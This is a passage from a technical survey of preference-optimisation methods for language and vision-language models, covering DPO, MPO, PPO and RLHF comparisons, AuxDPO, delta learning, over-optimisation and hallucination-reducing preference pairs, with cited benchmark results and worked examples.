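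The case for using all three losses in MPO (DPO, BCO and the generation loss) is weaker. With training on the full dataset, MPO scored higher than DPO with the generation loss on five of eight benchmarks and lower on three. It led by 67.0% to 66.4% on MathVista and by 25.7% to 23.4% on MathVision, a harder maths benchmark, but trailed by 79.2% to 80.4% on M3CoT. The MPO paper describes MPO as better overall, but a developer could leave out BCO with little drop in performance.

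MPO raised InternVL2-8B's score on MathVista from 58.3% to 67.0%, close to the 67.5% of the 76-billion-parameter model in the same family. The larger model rose to 70.9% with MPO. On MathVision, the smaller model went from 20.4% to 25.7%. Its gain of about 20 points on M3CoT is less impressive, because the training data include questions from that benchmark's training set. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone raised the smaller model's MathVista score to 64.2%, so about two thirds of the gain there came from good worked solutions and the other 2.8 points from everything that MPO adds to imitation.

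### MPO in the InternVL models

The InternVL developers made MPO a standard part of their training. *InternVL3* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes supervised fine-tuning after pre-training, followed by MPO with the same three losses. MPO improved scores on reasoning benchmarks by 0.5 to 4.5 points across all seven released model sizes, from 1 to 78 billion parameters. Outside the InternVL family, *Skywork-VL Reward* (2025) reports a rise from 69.2% to 73.5% on MathVista for a reasoning model trained with MPO when a new reward model helped to create the preference data, though this is evidence more for the reward model than for the loss.

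The improvement doesn't extend to every kind of visual task. *Seeing is Not Reasoning* (2025) tested step-by-step reasoning about physical scenes and found that the 78-billion-parameter InternVL2.5 and InternVL3 models both did worse on physics experiments with MPO than without it. MPO helped with written physics questions but tended to hurt when the model had to look closely or predict what would happen next. The paper suggests that MPO overfits to certain tasks, but it did not retrain the models to separate the effect of the loss from that of the data.

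## Where the pairs come from, and how DPO compares with reinforcement learning

In theory, DPO and RLHF lead to the same policy. The proof assumes that the data determine how any two responses compare, and that the policy can give any probability to any response. In practice, datasets contain only a few responses per prompt, and networks compute all their probabilities from shared weights. As a result, the two methods can produce quite different models, and the results depend on who wrote the responses in the pairs.

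### What a finite set of pairs leaves open

Public preference datasets often contain around 60,000 pairs. Each pair constrains one difference between two log-ratios, and possible responses vastly outnumber the pairs, so many policies fit the data equally well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme case, in which one label ranks y₁ above y₂ and another ranks y₂ above y₁. If the reference model gives the two responses equal probability, a policy can minimise the DPO loss while producing each of them 0.1% of the time and an unlabelled third response the other 99.8%.

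A reward model trained on the same pairs would also have to extrapolate to score the third response. But RLHF samples from the policy during training, so the KL penalty applies to the policy's responses even when they are not in the data. Suppose the reference model gives y₁, y₂ and y₃ probabilities of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. As long as the reward model scores y₃ no higher than y₁, the best policy under RLHF makes y₃ at most about 2% as likely as y₁, whereas the DPO loss sets no such limit.

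Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) prove this formally in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* Every policy that PPO can find using a reward model fitted to the data also minimises the DPO loss, but PPO cannot find every policy that minimises the DPO loss. Their counterexample exaggerates the problem, because its reference model gives the third response a probability of exactly zero, which a language model never does. They also trained small networks on an artificial task with eight prompts and eight responses. For one response missing from the data, DPO raised the probability from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such responses unlikely.

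According to *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025), earlier work by Song and colleagues proves that DPO needs data with wider coverage than RLHF does, because DPO has no other way to keep the policy close to the reference model.

### A policy that cannot represent the reward

Even perfect coverage isn't enough if the policy is too rigid. Gopalan and colleagues show this with three responses and a policy that has a single adjustable number, θ. Call the responses best, middle and worst, with true rewards of 3, 2 and 1. The policy's probabilities are

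$$\pi_\theta(\text{middle})=\frac{e^{\theta}}{Z},\qquad \pi_\theta(\text{best})=\frac{e^{-\theta}}{Z},\qquad \pi_\theta(\text{worst})=\frac{1}{Z}$$

where Z makes them add up to 1. Training starts at θ = 0, where each response has a probability of one third. Raising θ makes the middle response more likely and the best one less likely, and no value of θ raises both of them relative to the worst.

Now suppose that the labels are correct and unlimited in number, but that nearly all of them compare the middle response with the worst. The true reward gap for that pair is 1 and the implicit gap is βθ, so DPO sets θ = 1/β. This makes the middle response more likely, as the data ask, and pushes the best response down as a side effect. The outcome depends entirely on which comparison is most common. With β = 1:

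| Training | θ | Best | Middle | Worst | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, mostly middle against worst | 1.0 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| DPO, mostly middle against best | −0.5 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 2.20 |
| DPO, mostly best against worst | −2.0 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 2.75 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −1.0 | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 2.42 |

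In the second row, DPO made the model worse than it was before training. RLHF with an accurate reward model can't do this, because the reference model is one of the policies it optimises over and has a KL penalty of zero, so the optimal policy must have at least as high an average reward. DPO's failure also differs from likelihood displacement, in which both responses in a pair become less likely. Here the middle response gains probability and the best one loses it, even with perfect optimisation.

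Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds a free number δ to the implicit reward of each response during training:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)+\delta(x,y_w)-\delta(x,y_l)\big)$$

With no restriction, the δ values alone could fit all the labels and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore adds a penalty on the squared length of the average of δ(x, y) ∇log π_ref(y|x) over all the responses in the dataset. To a first approximation, the penalty is zero for exactly those changes to the reward that would leave the RLHF policy unchanged. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the middle response, −1 for the best and 0 for the worst, so the best and middle responses must have the same δ. The two values cancel when the loss compares these responses, so θ alone must fit that comparison, while δ absorbs the mismatch with the worst response. At β = 1, this gives θ = −0.5 for any mixture that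 includes all three comparisons. This moves θ in the right direction but only half as far as RLHF does, because the approximation is accurate only when β is large.

Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions with ten options each. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model answered 25.4% correctly before preference training. After training on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 61,000 general preference pairs, it scored 27.1% with DPO, 32.6% with DPOP and 39.3% with AuxDPO. The gap between DPO and AuxDPO was smaller when the model was trained on MMLU-Pro's own questions, where it scored 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO.

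These gains are large, but they don't establish that misspecification was the cause. The comparison is with other direct losses, not RLHF, and a free parameter for each response might help simply by absorbing wrong labels. Unlike the policy in the example, a model with billions of weights can also fit nearly any set of 60,000 pairs. It is more likely to have trouble with responses outside the data, where misspecification and poor coverage are hard to tell apart.

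### Off-policy, on-policy and iterative DPO

One answer to poor coverage is to train on the responses that the policy actually writes. The DPO loss stays the same and only the data change. Off-policy DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, usually written by other models. On-policy DPO creates its own:

1. **Sample.** The current policy writes several responses to each prompt.
2. **Score.** A reward model, an AI judge or a program such as a set of software tests scores each response.
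3. **Pair.** The highest-scoring response becomes y_w and the lowest-scoring one becomes y_l.
4. **Train.** The policy trains on these pairs with DPO, using the model that wrote the responses as the reference model.

Iterative DPO repeats all four steps with the newly trained policy. The data become slightly off-policy as soon as the weights change, so shorter rounds keep them closer to on-policy. With a new round at every training step, the method would be close to reinforcement learning. It would need a reward model and text generation during training, so it would no longer avoid most of the work that reinforcement learning requires.

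Xu and colleagues used SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels responses for both helpfulness and safety, to measure how much the source of the data matters. They started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned on general instructions and judged the results with the scoring models released alongside the dataset. Each row marked "+" adds a step to the one above it, and higher is better in both columns.

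| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| + fine-tuning on the dataset's safe responses first | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| + removing pairs with two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| + removing pairs with two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

Plain DPO did badly because the pairs were unlike anything the model would write. Fine-tuning on the safe responses before DPO brought the model closer to the data, while iterative DPO used pairs more like the model's own writing. Iterative DPO reached 99.7% safety in only two rounds, but its responses remained much less helpful than PPO's. The model evidently learned to be helpful from the pairs with two safe responses, since removing them lowered helpfulness by more than five points. The same mismatch arises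 with vision-language models, which often train on responses written by other models.

### DPO against PPO on the same data

Xu and colleagues also found that PPO did better than DPO on ordinary dialogue. GPT-4 preferred PPO's responses in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. Against iterative DPO, PPO won 36% of comparisons and lost 28%.

The gap was far wider for programming. On APPS, a benchmark of programming problems, each 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model had five attempts per problem. On the introductory problems, the fine-tuned model solved 38.6%, iterative DPO solved 34.2% and PPO solved 44.4%. On the competition problems, the figures were 3.9%, 3.7% and 9.1%. The labels came from running the code, so reward-model errors can't explain DPO's lower scores. On CodeContests, a harder benchmark, PPO raised the share of problems solved from 15.2% to 22.4%, while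 off-policy DPO solved none and wrote many meaningless snippets.

A score of zero suggests that training broke the model, so it is weak evidence of how well DPO could do. In the tests of MPO, adding a likelihood term to DPO nearly eliminated unreadable answers, but Xu and colleagues don't report trying one. They also put much more work into PPO's settings than into DPO's. PPO's advantage over the fine-tuned model depended on model size. With the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, PPO solved 29.4% of introductory problems and the fine-tuned model solved 30.0%.

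Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, separated the effect of the algorithm from that of the data more carefully. They trained Tülu 2, an openly released 13-billion-parameter model, with DPO and PPO on the same pairs from each of five datasets, and averaged the results on 11 benchmarks over six categories. PPO scored higher than DPO after training on each of the five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but 2.5 points lower in truthfulness.

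The choice of data had a much larger effect. Ivison and colleagues trained the same model with DPO on 14 datasets. The fine-tuned model's average score was 56.8 before DPO and between 51.5 and 61.0 afterwards, depending on the dataset. The worst dataset consisted of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous models, and training on it reduced the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. The best was a version of UltraFeedback in which an AI judge rated each response on several separate qualities. Dataset size mattered less than one might expect. HelpSteer, with 9,270 pairs, gave an average of 58.0, and Anthropic's dialogue dataset, with about 159,000, gave 58.1.

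With the best dataset, DPO reached 61.0, PPO 62.2, and PPO with a 70-billion-parameter reward model 62.8. The order was the same for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, at 64.1, 64.9 and 65.8. (One sentence in the paper says that DPO did better than PPO on Llama 3, but the scores say otherwise.)

### The case for DPO

Those scores can also support a case for DPO. PPO with the largest reward model gained 6.0 points over the fine-tuned Tülu 2, while DPO gained 4.2 and was much cheaper to run, mainly because it skips the slow text generation. A team with a limited budget could spend the savings on better pairs, which had a larger effect than the choice of algorithm in Ivison and colleagues' tests.

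PPO is also easy to get wrong. In Xu and colleagues' first attempt on APPS, with batches of 64, it cut the share of introductory problems solved from 38.6% to 18.0%. They needed rescaled rewards, much larger batches and a slowly updated reference model to reach 44.4%. Ivison and colleagues added maths and coding prompts to PPO's training with Llama 3, which should have helped with those tasks, but the average score fell from 65.8 to 58.9 and the reasoning score from 60.8 to 40.6. DPO can fail badly too, as it did on CodeContests, but it has fewer settings to get wrong, and another attempt takes little compute.

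A fixed set of pairs can also be reused. Developers can train a new model on it as soon as the model is released, and researchers can compare two losses on identical data. On-policy pairs no longer represent the model's outputs once the model changes, and each new batch needs new labels.

### Why training on the policy's own samples helps

It is not obvious why PPO or iterative DPO should do better. In the usual set-up, the reward model learns from the same pairs that DPO uses, so neither its scores for new responses nor samples from the policy add information about what people prefer. Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards and training finds the exact optimum.

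To see where this breaks down, they compared off-policy DPO with online DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using models from the open Pythia family. Both methods used the DPO loss, the same settings and the same number of training steps. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model picked the best and worst. The reward model was trained on the original pairs, starting from the same checkpoint as the policy. Online DPO clearly won, as judged by GPT-4o. A round of online DPO also improved a model already trained with off-policy DPO, although it added no human labels.

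Swamy and colleagues then tested several explanations for the gap. Nearly tripling the number of prompts made almost no difference, which suggests that the gap doesn't arise because more samples make optimisation easier. They also tested whether reward models make better use of varied data, by taking all the pairs from a single model. Online DPO starting from the fine-tuned model then did only about as well as off-policy DPO, as expected if varied data were the reason. But a round of online DPO after off-policy DPO still improved the results, so varied data can't be the whole explanation. Better control of the KL divergence can't explain the whole gap either, because both methods used the same form of regularisation.

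Accuracy on held-out preference pairs did differ. A separate reward model, which gives one score to the whole response, was the most accurate. A reward built from the policy's token log-probabilities was less accurate, and DPO's implicit reward, which also subtracts the reference model's log-probabilities, was the least accurate. Swamy and colleagues think this is because judging a summary is easier than writing one. A reward model can learn a simple rule from few examples, and reinforcement learning then searches only for policies that are best under some simple rule, whereas DPO has to learn the more complicated policy directly. In support of this, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as a reward model the same size as the policy.

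This is the best explanation so far, but the evidence for it comes mostly from one task and one family of small models. It also predicts that the advantage should shrink when judging a response is as hard as writing it. In programming, however, on-policy samples do add new information, because running the code gives results that were not in the preference pairs.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

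A well-known weakness of reinforcement learning is that a policy can be over-optimised against a learned reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human labellers and trained a second reward model on its labels. The paper found that optimising a policy too much against the second model can lower its gold score.

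DPO shows the same pattern even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β each. GPT-4 compared the results with human-written summaries. As the policy moved further from the reference model, its win rate rose and then fell. With a small β, which allows the most movement, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model got worse almost immediately. Of the three losses, IPO was the most resistant to this decline.

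The same curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also describes these win rates well. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the curve is

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

with constants a and b fitted to the data. It peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and falls from there. Knowing the shape is of limited help in practice, because a developer has to find a and b by generating text and having someone judge it.

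The training statistics didn't predict the decline. Among models of the same size, neither the DPO loss nor the share of pairs in the right order was related to the win rate. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline, so the models weren't merely learning to write longer summaries.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the fact that many policies fit the same pairs. In a toy task with three choices at each step, they trained a small network on a single preference between two sequences. All three losses moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the data. In RLHF, over-optimisation comes from reward hacking instead. Practitioners can defend against both in a similar way, by saving several checkpoints, generating responses to new prompts with each one, and keeping the best checkpoint.

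### Delta learning: the gap within a pair

When the loss compares two responses, the better one may not need to be good. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even when it could write a better response than either.

The first test of this used an artificial goal, the number of bold headings in a response. A 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model used 5.9 on average. Fine-tuning it on responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4, as expected. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings to two raised the number to 81.1, by which point almost every word was a heading. Reversing the preference reduced the number to 1.1, and when both responses had three headings, it barely changed. The model had learned to use more headings rather than to use three. The result also illustrates over-optimisation,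 because the pairs set no limit on the number of headings.

Their main experiment used the preference data for Tülu 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. In the original recipe, strong models answer 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o scores the answers at a cost of about 10,000 dollars. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took every preferred response from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and every rejected one from its 1.5-billion-parameter sibling, with no judge at all. They then trained the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on these pairs and measured its average score on 11 benchmarks:

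| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B preferred to Qwen 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B preferred to Llama 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B preferred to Qwen 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 |

The student ended up well ahead of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model whose responses it learned to prefer, which scores 57.5. About a third of the improvement came from AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge picks the better response, but accuracy on the MATH benchmark also rose, from 31.2% to 42.6%.

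Geng and colleagues prove that this can work in a much simpler setting, logistic regression, where a model is a direction in space and its accuracy depends on the angle between that direction and the true one. Each of two weak teachers points partly in the true direction and partly in a wrong one. Subtracting the weaker teacher from the stronger leaves a step that points somewhat in the true direction, however weak both are, but also contains a mixture of their errors. In a space with many dimensions, that mixture is usually almost at right angles to the student's own error, so a limited amount of training improves the student overall.

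The quality gap between the preferred and rejected responses isn't all that matters, though. In one experiment, preference data came from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, and GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 to 5. The benefit of training grew with the average gap up to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. The dataset with preferred responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter model helped less than its gap predicted, probably because those responses were much worse than what the student could already write. Training the student to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's responses to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made it worse. In those pairs, both responses were far better than the student's own, and training made both less likely.

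In other results, the preferred response matters more. In Wang and colleagues' work on MPO, fine-tuning on the preferred solutions alone produced about two thirds of the gain on MathVista. Those solutions had passed a check for the right answer, so they were better than the model's usual output. Geng and colleagues also found that fine-tuning helps only when the responses come from a model stronger than the student. But even fine-tuning on the 72-billion-parameter model's responses helped less than DPO with preferred responses from the 3-billion-parameter model. That comparison somewhat favours DPO, because the Tülu model had already been fine-tuned on strong data and had less to gain from imitation.

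The two findings are compatible if the preferred response has to be roughly as good as the student's own. Improving it helps until it reaches that level, after which DPO gains little from further improvement as long as the gap between the preferred and rejected responses is wide enough. Ivison and colleagues' results support this, since correctly choosing the better response in each pair mattered more than having strong models write both. Whether this holds for much larger students is unknown, because Geng and colleagues tested it on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

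### How developers combine the methods

Developers now tend to use DPO alongside reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 goes through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks such as maths problems, where a program can check the answer. The Allen Institute trained Olmo 3, released in late 2025, in the same three stages and used delta learning to build its preference pairs.

This order suits each method's strengths. A program can't check whether an explanation is clear or an answer is polite, so training for these qualities needs comparisons, which DPO can learn from with little compute. For maths and code, a program that checks correctness replaces the learned reward model and can score any number of new attempts. Reasoning models rely heavily on this last stage, in which they learn through reinforcement learning on their own attempts. Swamy and colleagues give OpenAI's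 o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples.

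## DPO with an image in the prompt, and why the image can be ignored

To train a vision-language model with DPO, one adds the image m to the input and leaves the rest of the loss alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(m,x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid m,x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid m,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid m,x)}\Big)\Big]$$

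The partition function is now Z(m, x), and it still cancels because both responses in a pair have the same image and prompt. This loss is a response-contrast term because it compares two responses to the same image.

Most early work kept this loss and focused on the preference pairs. A model can learn to describe images accurately from a pair only if the pair's two responses differ in accuracy.

### Making the pairs

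In *Silkie*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2023) had a stronger model rank the responses. They collected about 80,000 instructions and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 12, respond to each one. GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model, rated every response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, and the response with the higher average was preferred. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4V on 83.1% of a sample of 100 comparisons. Training Qwen-VL-Chat, an open vision-language model, on these pairs raised its MMHal-Bench score from 2.89 to 3.02 out of 6.

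Averaging the ratings can favour the less faithful response. A response rated 5, 3 and 5 averages 4.33 and is preferred to one rated 3, 4 and 5, which is more faithful but averages 4.00. The labels also depend heavily on which model wrote the response. GPT-4V gave its own responses an average of 4.70 and those of the next best model 3.98, so a policy could predict many labels by recognising GPT-4V's style. Style alone was a poor training signal, though. The MMHal-Bench score fell to 2.81 when Li and colleagues always preferred GPT-4V's response, whatever its rating.

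For RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues had annotators correct responses instead of ranking them. The corrected version is the preferred response and the original is the rejected one. On average, annotators corrected 2.65 segments in a response of 64 words. Two independently written responses also differ in wording and style, and some of those differences happen to correlate with the label. A correction leaves most of the text unchanged, so it removes many of these differences. In the RLHF-V tests, 200 corrected pairs reduced hallucination about as much as 2,200 ranked pairs from Sun and colleagues.

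*Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2024) avoids the expense of human corrections by adding errors to good responses. Its method, POVID, takes 17,000 responses from LLaVA's training data as the preferred ones and has GPT-4V insert plausible errors to make the rejected ones. In one example, GPT-4V added fishing poles to a description of two men in a boat. A second stage adds noise to the image during training. At each position, the policy picks its most likely word given the noisy image and the preceding words of the correct response, and these words form another rejected response. POVID scores that response with the noisy image as input, so its partition function is Z(m′, x), which does not cancel against the preferred response's Z(m, x).

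*RLAIF-V* (2024) avoids both human labour and GPT-4V by having open models check each response claim by claim, which is easier than judging a long description as a whole. The policy writes both responses in a pair, so the label can't depend on which model wrote them. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Entity-Centric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists results for several methods that start from the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. The original model hallucinates an object in 52.3% of Object HalBench descriptions, compared with 40.4% for POVID and 8.5% for RLAIF-V. The methods also differ in the amount of data and the number of training rounds, so the choice of pairs may not account for the whole gap.

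### Rewriting on-policy

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of that gap to where the responses came from. The errors that GPT-4V injects differ from the policy's own, so making them less likely does little to stop the policy's usual mistakes. Corrected responses do address those mistakes, but the corrections may be sentences that the policy would hardly ever generate. When the policy generates both responses, they are easy to learn from, but both may contain the same hallucination, in which case the pair does not train the policy to avoid it.

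DPO can learn a preferred response that has almost no probability under the reference model. Some have argued that it can't because the KL divergence would become infinite, but that happens only if the reference probability is exactly zero. If the reference model gives a response a log-probability of −200, producing it 1% of the time adds only about 2 to the divergence.

The argument about the gradient is more convincing. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the preferred response from −200 to −150 and leaves that of the rejected response unchanged. At β = 0.1 the margin is then 5, and the pair's weight in the gradient has fallen from 0.5 to 0.007. Training on this pair has nearly stopped, although the policy may still be very unlikely to write the preferred response.

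Yang and colleagues' remedy is on-policy alignment (OPA-DPO). The policy first responds to each prompt, and GPT-4V rewrites the wrong sentences with as few changes as possible. They then fine-tune the policy on the rewritten responses and on the dataset's own correct responses. The fine-tuned model is both the starting point and the reference model for DPO, so the corrections are already fairly likely when preference training begins. Fine-tuning on safe responses before DPO helped in Xu and colleagues' safety experiments for much the same reason.

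With 4,800 examples, OPA-DPO reduced the hallucination rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B by a further 13.26% on AMBER and 5.39% on Object HalBench compared with the previous best method, which used 16,000. OPA-DPO's final stage also includes a loss that compares images, so the improvement can't all be attributed to on-policy data. But Yang and colleagues also trained LLaVA-1.5-13B on the same data with and without the fine-tuning step, and the results were much better with it.

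### Giving some words more weight

A hallucination may take up only a few words of a long description, yet DPO counts every token's log-ratio equally. Yu and colleagues replace the log-probability of a response with a weighted average, in which the corrected tokens C count γ times as much as the unchanged tokens U:

$$\frac{1}{|U|+\gamma|C|}\Big[\sum_{i\in U}\log\pi(y_i\mid m,x,y_{<i})+\gamma\sum_{i\in C}\log\pi(y_i\mid m,x,y_{<i})\Big]$$

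They use γ = 5. If 6 of 60 tokens are corrections, those 6 make up 36% of the total weight instead of 10%.

There is little evidence that the weighting itself helps. Human judges found hallucinations in 55.5% of responses to a set of 146 questions after weighted training and 57.5% after ordinary DPO on the same pairs, a difference of three responses. The starting model's rate was 74.7%, and about half of the total improvement came before preference training, from fine-tuning on human-written answers to questions about images.

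Later methods choose the important tokens automatically. The method of Wu and colleagues gives more weight to words for key objects, which it has already located to construct the pairs. Other methods give more weight to tokens whose probability depends strongly on the image. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) object that favouring these tokens reinforces what the model already recognises and neglects what it misses (*Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models*). If a model recognises the men in a picture but not the ships behind them, the probability of "men" will depend strongly on the image and that of "ships" will not, so "ships" will get less weight.

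Their method, UE-DPO, compares the image m with a blurred copy m′. Let a be the actual token at some position in a response, and let â be the token that the policy finds most likely there when it has only the blurred image. Write s(a | m) for the score that the policy gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. UE-DPO calculates two quantities:

$$u=s(\hat a\mid m)-s(a\mid m)\qquad\qquad d=s(a\mid m)-s(a\mid m')$$

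A high u means that the policy favours its blurred-image guess over the actual token even with the clear image. A low d means that the clear image hardly helps it to predict the actual token. In a preferred response, a token with low d gets the weight

$$\lambda=1+\alpha\,\sigma\Big(\frac{u-\mu}{\varsigma}\Big)$$

where α sets the strength of the effect, and μ and ς adjust for the typical size and spread of u. Suppose that "ships" has a low d and a u of 2. With α = 0.5, μ = 0 and ς = 1, its weight is 1.44, while words that the policy already connects with the image keep a weight of 1. In rejected responses, UE-DPO instead reduces the weight of tokens with high d, especially when u is also high, because a rejected response can contain correct observations that the policy should not unlearn.

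The weight multiplies the policy's log-probability but not the reference model's, so the weighted log-ratios are not zero at the start of training. If "ships" begins with a log-probability of −3, its weighted log-ratio is already −1.32. Preferred responses therefore start at a disadvantage, which increases the gradient on the pair. The method also relies on the policy to identify what it fails to recognise in the image. If the policy would have written "boats" instead, u can be high for "ships" even though the policy recognises them.

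### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. *Seeing Through the Chain* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of them, R1-Onevision and MM-Eureka, hallucinated more on AMBER than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the base model used for comparison. On 300 photographs, the reasoning models also gave less attention to the image. Attention here means the weights that a model's layers put on earlier tokens, which are only a rough guide to the information the model uses.

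Final answers usually contained a hallucination when the chain of thought did, and almost never otherwise. Fang and colleagues interpret this as cause and effect, although a confusing image could also produce errors in both the chain and the answer.

C3PO first fine-tunes the model on its own reasoning chains after removing the 10% of tokens that carry the least information. Qwen3-VL, a stronger open model, then corrects each chain using the image and the right answer. DPO trains the model to prefer the corrected chain to the original, to one written with part of the image masked, and to one written under an instruction to rely on prior knowledge. A second DPO loss compares each chain together with its answer, and an anchor term keeps the preferred text from becoming less likely. C3PO scores all the chains with the original image, so the partition functions cancel, which they don't in POVID's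 second stage.

### Training without the images

In *MDPO*, Wang and colleagues tested whether DPO uses the images in its training data. They trained Bunny-3B, a small open vision-language model, on 10,000 pairs from the *Silkie* dataset, then repeated the training with every image removed. The two versions had about the same overall score on MMHal-Bench, and the one trained without images may have been slightly better. Wang and colleagues call this problem unconditional preference, meaning that the model learns which responses are preferable in general rather than which response fits the image. Adding more pairs did not improve ordinary DPO's results.

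Ordinary DPO had achieved little in this experiment, so removing the images had little improvement to undo. It raised Bunny's score only from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6. The benchmark has eight categories of 12 questions, and without the category about the environment, the average would have fallen slightly. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO on the same pairs increased the share of MMHal-Bench responses with hallucinations from 57% to 65%.

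Bunny could still use what it had learned about images in earlier training, because Wang and colleagues removed the images only from the preference data. Text alone can also teach habits that reduce hallucination, such as making fewer claims or avoiding guesses about details. The result shows that, for this model and this dataset, the images added no measurable benefit to preference training.

### How text alone can satisfy the loss

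The algebra explains how this can happen. Let g(x, y) be any function of the prompt and the response that does not depend on the image, and suppose that training changes the policy to

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid m,x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid m,x)\,e^{g(x,y)}}{C(m,x)}$$

where C(m, x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The log-ratio of a response is then g(x, y) − log C(m, x). Subtracting one log-ratio from the other removes C, and the margin is

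$$\Delta=\beta\big[g(x,y_w)-g(x,y_l)\big]$$

The loss no longer depends on the image. If g is larger for the preferred response in every pair, scaling g up brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero. This policy is also optimal for the reward βg(x, y), so DPO's derivation still holds, but for a reward that does not depend on the image.

For example, suppose that the question is "What colour is the car?" and the only training pair has a picture of a red car, with "red" preferred to "blue". Training could raise g for "red" by 4 relative to "blue":

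| Image | Probability of "red" before | Probability of "red" after | Log-ratio of "red" | Log-ratio of "blue" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red car | 0.80 | 0.995 | 0.22 | −3.78 | 4 |
| Blue car | 0.05 | 0.74 | 2.70 | −1.30 | 4 |

At β = 0.1, the loss on the training pair falls from 0.693 to 0.513. The policy's output still depends on the image, since "red" remains more likely for the red car than for the blue one. But that difference comes entirely from the reference model, and the policy now usually gives the wrong answer for the blue car.

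A second pair would prevent this. If the data also contained the blue car, with "blue" preferred to "red", the same change would give that pair a loss of 0.913. The average over both pairs would be 0.713, which is higher than before training. No function of the text alone can put both pairs in the right order, so the policy would have to use the image.

Ordinary datasets seldom contain such matched pairs, especially for long descriptions. A pattern in the text, such as a cautious tone or the style of a particular model, can recur across thousands of images, while each visual detail may matter for only a few pairs. Weighting individual tokens doesn't remove this problem, because a policy can also learn a general preference for or against those tokens.

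Whether to blame the loss or the data is therefore partly a matter of perspective. The loss allows the policy to ignore the image, and the data determine whether the policy can reach a low loss that way. Wang and colleagues emphasise the loss and proposed an extra term that compares images. But RLAIF-V cut hallucination sharply with the ordinary DPO loss and the policy's own responses. Wang and colleagues' experiment can't settle the question, because it used only one dataset, in which knowing who wrote a response already helps a good deal in predicting its label.

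### Perplexity with and without the image

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization*, also attribute the problem to the data. They point out that the two responses in a DPO pair often differ in wording and style, so the model learns to choose between phrasings. They propose a loss over two images and two responses, partly because of a test on a model before any preference training.

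The test uses 1,000 captions from CounterCurate, a collection of image pairs that differ in some detail, such as a dog in one and a cat in the other. It measures the perplexity of each caption with the matching image, with the contradictory image and with no image. Perplexity is e raised to the negative average log-probability per token, so a caption with an average of −2 has a perplexity of 7.4. A lower value means that the text is easier for the model to predict.

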